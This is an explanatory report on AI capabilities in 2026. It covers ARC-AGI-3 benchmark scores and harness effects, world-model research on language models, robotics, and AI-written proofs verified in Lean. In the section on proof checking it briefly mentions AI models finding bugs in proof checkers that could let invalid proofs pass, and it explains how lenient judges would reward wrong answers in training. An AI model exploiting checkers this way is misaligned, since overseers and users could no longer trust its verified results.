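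ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can take at most seven kinds of action, including a click and an undo. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might find that one key moves a block, that the block opens a gate, and that the next level begins when something reaches the other side.

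The designers took several steps to make the games new. They excluded letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and avoided similarities to existing video games. They considered two games too similar if one program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two people completed it on first seeing it. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones and deliberately unlike them, so practice on the public games should help less with the private ones.

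### How the action score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns, by counting actions. For each level, the designers take a fairly good human result as the baseline h. If the AI needs a actions and doesn't beat the baseline, it scores

(h / a)²

An AI that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

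Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 32%

The percentage therefore depends on how many actions an AI takes, not only on how many games it solves. An AI that completed every level with five times as many actions as the baseline would score only 4%. Low scores in the first months didn't necessarily mean that models had understood nothing, and small improvements in efficiency can raise a middling score a lot.

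Reasoning, calculations and calls to tools don't count as actions. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much experience a system needs, but it leaves out how much computation goes into each move.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The table separates ARC Prize's standard harness, which saves only a model's notes, from provider adapters, which are built for one company's system and also save the model's reasoning. The March and July scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the September scores come from ARC Prize. The latest scores, which the foundation released on 4 December, come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

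| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.51% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These results count heavily against the prediction that LLMs break down on unfamiliar problems. In April the foundation wrote that even the latest reasoning models showed limited ability in new domains. Five months later Astra could efficiently work out the goals and rules of games it had never seen. Even with the standard harness, scores rose eightfold between July and September.

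Labs may have trained their newer models on thousands of similar games, and the foundation can't inspect that training. It tries to discount such preparation on its official leaderboard, but can only partly do so. The private games also share some features with the public ones, such as the grid, the controls and the division into levels. So the scores don't show that a model could solve every problem, however unfamiliar. To keep Marcus's prediction, a critic now has to say in advance which problems are too unfamiliar for a model to solve.

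### Memory or outside help?

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about what the low ARC-AGI-3 scores in the first half of 2026 meant. The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three recurring mistakes in the models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI blamed the test software for much of the trouble. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company said it was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games even though the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

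According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a compressed history. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

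Astra's scores show an even bigger effect. Each cell gives the score and the cost of the whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning switched off. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The competition's best research paper took a similar approach. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues stored everything a model had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

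The foundation has good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The people who wrote the harness had solved part of the first game for the model. The foundation now excludes all scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

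OpenAI's adapter doesn't seem to give that kind of help. It contains the memory features the company offers for other work, and Astra had to discover each game's rules and goal itself. People who play the games also remember their plans from one move to the next. Constantin's headline therefore overstates how much the harness helped. Sol, with the same two features, reached only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the difference between it and Astra with an adapter must come from the model.

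The standard score is still useful because it compares companies' models under the same conditions and shows how well a model chooses what to write down. Constantin notes that many reports, including one in The Next Web, the outlet that published the article, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two models ran in different harnesses. The adapter score is the better guide to whether an LLM-based system can learn an unfamiliar game.

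Other harnesses give the model more direction. Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. But they used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so this isn't one model's score on a first attempt. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Telling a model to write and test rules helps it more than preserving its earlier thoughts does, though good scientists are also trained to work this way.

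### Cheaper systems and systems without an LLM

ARC Prize also runs competitions that limit entrants' computing power and bar internet access. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams took part in 2026. Four passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test is still unclaimed. Tufa Labs' entry at the June milestone used a small open LLM that, according to ARC Prize, played the games by writing and running Python.

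*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which runs several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open LLM that Frieder shrank to fit the competition's hardware. For the grid puzzles, each copy writes programs that might turn the first grid of a pair into the second, and tests them on the examples. Another agent then inspects the results and revises the answers. For the games, the agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system doesn't update any parameters on the test games.

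AlexNot, by Case and Danger, repeatedly changes and combines candidate programs to find a short one that reproduces the example grids. The programs must explain the examples accurately, but shorter ones score better because they are more likely to capture a real rule than to list exceptions. Hand-written routines for spotting familiar patterns guide the search. AlexNot contains no neural network, and people can read every step of its reasoning.

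| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program search | 13.33% |
| AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 winner | Symbolic search and a neural network | 31.53% |
| A 76-million-parameter network | Neural network trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Frieder's system | LLM agents that write programs | 87.22% |

The gap of more than 50 points between the LLM agents and the rest matters, but small differences mean little because AlexNot's own score comes from the public tasks and the others from the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger showed that symbolic reasoning could make some progress on this kind of test, as they had hoped, but the language model system scored far higher. Much of the ability of Frieder's agents comes from running code, so the result also supports combining LLMs with symbolic methods. Frieder's title refers to the finding that no single component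 explained the score.

AlexNot is far cheaper to run. It takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035, so 240 tasks would cost less than a cent. Frieder's system had four L4 graphics chips for 12 hours. If each chip rents for about $0.75 an hour, that comes to $36, or about 15 cents a task across 240 tasks. The LLM agents cost roughly 4,000 times as much per task and scored six to seven times as high.

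The LLM agents look cheap on the games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% using nine hours on one large chip, which cost perhaps $20, whereas Astra's standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. The two systems played different private games, and Frieder built and partly trained his system for this competition, while Astra was tested as a general-purpose model. The foundation would count Frieder's result as evidence of good engineering and only Astra's as evidence about general intelligence. But the comparison shows how much preparation can raise a score, so it matters whether labs also prepared their models for this kind of game.

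### What a harder test would measure

Astra has matched people on these games by Chollet's standard of efficient learning if efficiency is measured only in actions, but not if it includes cost. Its best run cost about $340 per game across 55 games, most of which take people only a few minutes. A fuller measure of efficiency would count computation as well as actions, and ideally some of the training too, but no lab publishes enough information for outsiders to do that.

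The foundation's remaining objection in early 2026 was that AI reasoning was still limited by what a model already knew (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC-AGI-3*, whose benchmark Chollet designed, added that this reasoning worked in fields where results can be checked exactly. People, by contrast, can reason about subjects they know almost nothing about. Astra's success weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because every game clearly shows when a player has completed a level. A test without that signal would show whether a model can decide for itself that it has understood something.

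According to Faisal, the foundation now wants to test the "invention gap", its term for tasks that need new ideas and not only new uses of known ones. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Invention is hard to score because a designer who knows a puzzle's answer may have built the puzzle from familiar ideas, and a computer can't easily recognise a good idea that nobody expected.

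One possible test would be a long series of problems that are slow to solve with known methods, but where discovering a single new concept makes all the later ones easy. For example, someone who has only Roman numerals can multiply by repeated addition, but a person who invents place value needs far fewer steps. Testers could look for a lasting drop in the number of steps. Place value is already in every LLM's training data, so the designers would need concepts that aren't, and would have to replace them as soon as someone published the solutions.

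## Do language models build models of the world?

GPT-6 Astra learned to win unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. It may have done this by forming a world model of each game and using it to predict what a move would do. LeCun thinks LLMs lack such models, at least of the physical world. Accurate predictions alone don't show that a system has a world model, since a printed tide table predicts high water accurately but contains nothing about the moon.

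Researchers therefore run other tests. They try to read the state of a situation from the numbers inside a network. Because a network may hold information it never uses, they also change those numbers and check whether the output changes to match. They also test the network in situations its training didn't cover, where a correct model of the world would still work but a learned habit might not.

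### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so a list of moves gives little direct information about what the board looks like.

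In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc, and the network never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The researchers then trained a new copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

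To look for a representation of the board inside the network, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the numbers in one layer whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% for an untrained network. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up the numbers with fixed weights, was always wrong on at least 20%.

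*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the simpler probe failed. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Black's discs are "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" on the next turn, so no fixed weights can pick out black on every turn. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" labels were highly accurate. This strengthens the result, because a complicated probe might compute the board state from the moves, whereas a linear probe only takes a weighted sum, which can hardly calculate the rules of Othello.

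Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network got an average of 0.12 moves wrong per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had done nothing. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have been in the training data.

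*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too learned the layout of the board. These experiments refute the claim that next-token training can only produce "stochastic parrots" that learn which tokens go together. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so the results don't show that LLMs model less constrained settings, such as a kitchen, equally well.

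### Good directions from an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading as evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical kind of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players simply fill the board. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

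Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. They turned each trip into a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. For pairs of places that weren't in its training data, a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network 91% of the time.

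The researchers then tried to reconstruct the street map that would make the networks' directions correct. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The flaws mattered when the taxi had to take unplanned turns. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route to the destination.

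| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step, roughly a third of trips that long would include at least one (1 − 0.99^40). The success rate fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was often enough to make a trip fail, whereas a driver with a correct map would find another route.

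The network trained on random walks performed far better, but its map was also incoherent. It often failed to treat two routes to the same corner as leading to the same place.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

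They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. Newton's law is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this law from the orbits should have needed only a few examples. Instead its predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law for each of five groups of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, with no distance in it at all. The program recovered Newton's law from a simpler model that received the true masses and positions, so the task itself was possible.

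Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found two main causes. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training it had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned their order only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

It could also look back over a long stretch of each orbit. That is enough to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt,

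next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends on the distance to the sun. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer plain coordinates, added noise during training to make it more stable, and let it see only the most recent positions. It could no longer fit the whole curve, and representations of force appeared inside it.

Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but here people had to limit the context to the recent past, which they already knew was enough. LLM developers have instead been making contexts longer.

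### Why both results can be true

Next-token training rewards whatever is enough to predict the next token. In millions of random Othello games, almost any arrangement of discs can appear, and the legal moves depend on where the discs are, so keeping track of the board is a good way to predict legal moves. A network trained only on shortest taxi routes never has to recover from a wrong turn, so its training doesn't penalise a map that is wrong away from those routes.

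In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues found the same difference within Othello when they retested both networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games passed their tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately after a forced move. The championship network had also seen far fewer games, about 110,000 instead of 20 million, so the amount of data may matter as well as the variety.

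Even a good internal board can be incomplete. An error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square per board. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the whole board. The drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board, so the networks had learned enough of the board for the job they were trained to do.

Alaswad and colleagues, who favour explicit world models, accept that LLMs contain some structure of this kind. They object that next-token training doesn't force this structure to be consistent about cause and effect. In ordinary text, a falling barometer is associated with rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. They acknowledge that a system trained only on passive video could make the same mistake, so the argument supports learning from actions more than it supports video over text.

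Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they show what next-token training can produce but not whether it does so in a commercial LLM. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested models that included commercial ones on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues would fit. Today's reasoning models have room to list all six arrangements and eliminate those the clues rule out.

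### A small text model beside much larger ones

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, published on 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun compared LLMs with a small text model trained with LeCun's method, JEPA. Both men work at LeCun's company, AMI Labs. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, Cadot (2026) quotes an AI influencer's reaction, "Yann LeCun was right".

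The comparison uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each caption, the researchers find the ten other captions whose internal numbers in the text model are most similar. For the matching picture, they find the ten most similar pictures according to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. The score is

overlap = average number of neighbours in common / 10

If a lighthouse caption and the lighthouse picture have two neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.2. Random choices would average about 0.01.

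| Text model | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA text model | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Same network and texts, next-token training | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The JEPA model learned by matching different descriptions of the same picture. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token training instead matches the start of a document with its continuation. Both parts share the author's style as well as the subject, so the network uses some of its capacity on style. They also prove that under ideal conditions, JEPAs trained separately on text and pictures learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. Those conditions never hold exactly, because real captions leave out much of what is in a picture.

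The comparison between the two small models is the most convincing part, because they had the same design and the same texts. The comparison with Qwen is weaker. A captioning program wrote two of the three descriptions of each picture from the picture itself, so the text gave the JEPA model information about how things look. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with paraphrases written from text alone cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The 0.184 score also leaves out a fourth training run, which used a different setting and scored 0.121, though the average of all four was still higher than Qwen's score.

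Even the full gap between JEPA and Qwen is only 0.3 of a neighbour out of ten. The LLMs in the comparison date from 2024. Agreeing with a vision model about which things are similar is also not the same as predicting what will happen. Balestriero and LeCun say their theory doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun wants to use in robots.

Although Qwen learned from text, its overlap with a vision model is about 15 times what chance would give. The paper is good evidence that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn how the visible world is organised, but it also suggests that LLMs learn some of that organisation.

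### The rules that Astra wrote down

A reasoning model can also build a world model in the text it writes. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. A note of this kind might read "key 2: block moves right unless wall; block on red opens gate".

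Rules like these predict the consequences of the player's own actions, which is how LeCun defines a world model. They also worked in situations Astra hadn't met, the test that the taxi networks failed. Astra did much worse when the software discarded its earlier reasoning, so it was probably using the written rules to choose its moves, not just adding them as commentary. A more direct check would be to change one rule in its notes during a game and see whether its next move changed to match, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's board.

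Astra's success shows that a language model can form a working model of a small world while acting in it. The games are unusually easy to describe in written rules because everything happens on a grid and in turns. A rule for pouring soup would have to cover the weight of the pan, the angle of the wrist and the thickness of the soup, all of which a cook accounts for without putting them into words.

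### Robots and cars

Many of the best-known robot systems grew out of language models, although LeCun thinks the gap is most obvious in the physical world. Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, was an early vision-language-action model. Its developers took a model trained on text and images from the web, represented each component of a robot's movement as one of 256 values, and trained the model to produce those values as tokens. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, RT-2 chose a rock. On tasks that weren't in its robot training data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which wasn't trained on the web data.

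That is useful knowledge about the world, and it came from the web. But a vision-language-action model usually maps images directly to actions without predicting the results, so it can choose the right rock and still fail to predict that its grip is about to slip.

智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) describes JEPA Dots, a new system that takes instructions in language and predicts the results of a robot's actions. It builds on LeWAM, a robot model by Fu and colleagues. Its developers noticed that if the instruction is mixed into the robot's picture of the scene, changing the instruction can change the prediction even when the action stays the same. If the robot reaches for a red cup, for example, the result should be the same whether the user asked for that cup or the blue one beside it. JEPA Dots therefore keeps the instruction away from the part that predicts results.

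With 39 million parameters, JEPA Dots completed 84.9% of trials on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms. Two small vision-language-action models had scored 78.7% and 82.8%. JEPA Dots had trained on those tasks, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones. Larger models have scored higher, including OpenVLA-OFT, which contains a 7-billion-parameter LLM and reached about 97% in 2025.

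High LIBERO scores may be fragile. In October 2025 a harder version, LIBERO-Plus, showed that modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position, cut success from 95% to below 30%. Some models ignored the instruction. This looks a lot like the taxi networks, which did well until something pushed them off their usual routes.

Homes vary far more than a simulated table does. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes. The model includes a small LLM from Google. That October the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned for remote human operators to guide it through chores it couldn't yet do alone. These facts are more than a year old, but LeCun was still citing household chores as an unsolved problem in October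 2026.

Self-driving cars are much further along. In 2025, Waymo carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its own researchers found that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. In December 2025 the company described a system in which one network combines data from cameras, radar and lasers for fast reactions, while a vision-language model trained with Gemini helps with rare situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead. An LLM's knowledge contributes, but most of the driving skill comes from driving data and other kinds of networks.

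Waymo's record shows that some of today's AI can operate safely in the physical world, but it doesn't show that LLMs can. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars needed far more. He attributes the difference to the world model the teenager built over the previous 17 years. Supporters of LLMs can answer that training on web data gives a robot a similar head start, as it did for RT-2.

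### What would count against each side

Household robots may lag for reasons unrelated to language models, so a fair experiment would train three systems on the same robot for the same number of hours. One would start from an LLM trained on text and images, another from a JEPA trained on video, and the third with no pretraining. Researchers would then test all three on new chores in unfamiliar homes.

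If the system built on an LLM did as well as the JEPA and far better than the one trained from scratch, LeCun would have little reason to call language models a dead end for robots. If the JEPA clearly won, and its lead grew as both systems got larger, supporters of LLMs could no longer expect scaling to close the gap. If a hybrid of the two won, the result would be harder to interpret unless the researchers also tested the hybrid with each part removed in turn.

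Researchers could test for world models more cheaply, without robots, by describing an invented city to a leading LLM through thousands of routes, then closing some streets and asking for new directions. A model that had worked out the map would lose little accuracy, even when the closures required routes very different from those described. If models allowed to reason at length failed repeatedly, that would be strong evidence against the claim that LLMs form coherent models of what they read about. Success would be evidence that they don't behave like the 2024 networks trained on taxi routes.

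## Does success in mathematics and code carry over to other work?

A program can tell whether an answer is right in board games, route finding and mathematics, but not in most paid work. No program can show whether an advertising campaign is any good or whether a company is building the right product. LLMs solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in 2026. How much that matters for general AI depends on whether the models are also getting better at work that is hard to check.

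### Six months in mathematics

The run began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams calls the first somewhat famous problem solved by an LLM. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution in 2000. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results in one day. Williams counts 706, while *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, counts 377 and reports that almost all came from a simple prompt.

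The October results included two proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson explains it simply by comparing the primes with a model in which each whole number x has an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by at most a little more than √n. When n is one million, the model predicts about 78,630 primes and there are 78,498. The gap of about 130 is well below √n, which is 1,000. The October proofs limit the gap only to roughly n^(7/8). When n is 10^24, that limit is 10^21, compared with about 10^12 under the full hypothesis.

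Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a very large table quickly, but the new proofs show that no similarly short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

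### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge's method descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, several times over. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then

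N ≤ d / m

With a degree of 1,000 and 20 repeats, there can be at most 50 solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. According to the note Alpöge published with the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. There they tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, or about 1,000 links when X is one million. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

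He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. His timeline starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November. Tao (2026) states in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the model was an internal one.

Nobody has tested how far the same model would have got without Alpöge, or with a less expert partner. OpenAI's October results come closest to such a test, and they show that models can do a great deal of new mathematics from simple prompts. But the hardest result of the year came from a model working with a specialist who had prepared for the problem since he was a student.

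### How people checked 17.4 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), volunteers found that the code has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no explanatory comments. Claude had also tried to write the argument in English, but the attempts ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge didn't publish them. Both Marcus and Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, mistakenly give 250,000 pages as the length of the proof itself.

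The Lean and Mathlib communities answered four questions before they certified the result:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a subtly different one? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
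4. Is every step valid? Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last question had become more pressing during 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, built a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Aaronson pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

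A Lean check covers only the formal statement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof. Anyone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean certificate would have been relying on an argument that nobody had checked.

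Ordinary written proofs are much slower to check. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

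### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^5000 = 99.3%

On average there will be five right answers and 4,995 wrong ones. A perfect checker would almost always find a right answer, even though the model fails 99.9% of the time. A user who has no checker and picks an answer at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a right one, the same as if the model had tried once. The table shows the results for judges that accept all five right answers but also some wrong ones.

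| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 55 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | about 505 | 1% |
| All of them | 5,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose only one answer in 1,000 is correct. A judge that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one. If a developer used this judge to give rewards in training, most of the rewards would go to wrong answers, and the model would learn to produce more like them. A proof checker avoids this problem and can grade as many attempts as the developer has the computing power to run, which is why reinforcement learning has worked so well in mathematics.

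The example assumes that attempts are independent. This favors the model, because a model may fail at some problems no matter how often it tries, as GPT-4 did in Blocksworld.

Code is only partly checkable. Tests can show that a program gives the right output for the cases they cover, but not that other programmers can maintain it or that it does what the customer needed.

This is also why it matters when companies leave out failure rates, as Marcus had complained in October that OpenAI did in the report on its release. The 377 results would mean a success rate of 38% if the company tried 1,000 problems, but below 0.4% if it tried 100,000. A model with either rate is valuable in mathematics, where a checker can throw away the failures. For legal advice, a model that is right 38% of the time might be some use to an expert, but one that is right 0.4% of the time would be useless.

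### Another Deep Blue?

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He emphasises that Alpöge guided the work and that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, and says medicine has nothing like them. He also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax return.

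Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with Alpöge, had made the same comparison in September. "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," he wrote in a statement quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). *After Math* connects the remark with the fear that AI will "solve" mathematics in the way many people think it has solved chess. A machine could overtake people in one field, as Buckmaster suggested, and still be of little use in others, as Marcus argues.

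Mathematics resembles chess more than LLMs resemble Deep Blue, because Deep Blue could only play chess and LLMs are general-purpose. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that one underlying model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, designed three working electronic devices and helped engineers move software from one system to another. But all of these are fairly easy to test, so they don't answer Marcus's main point that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else.

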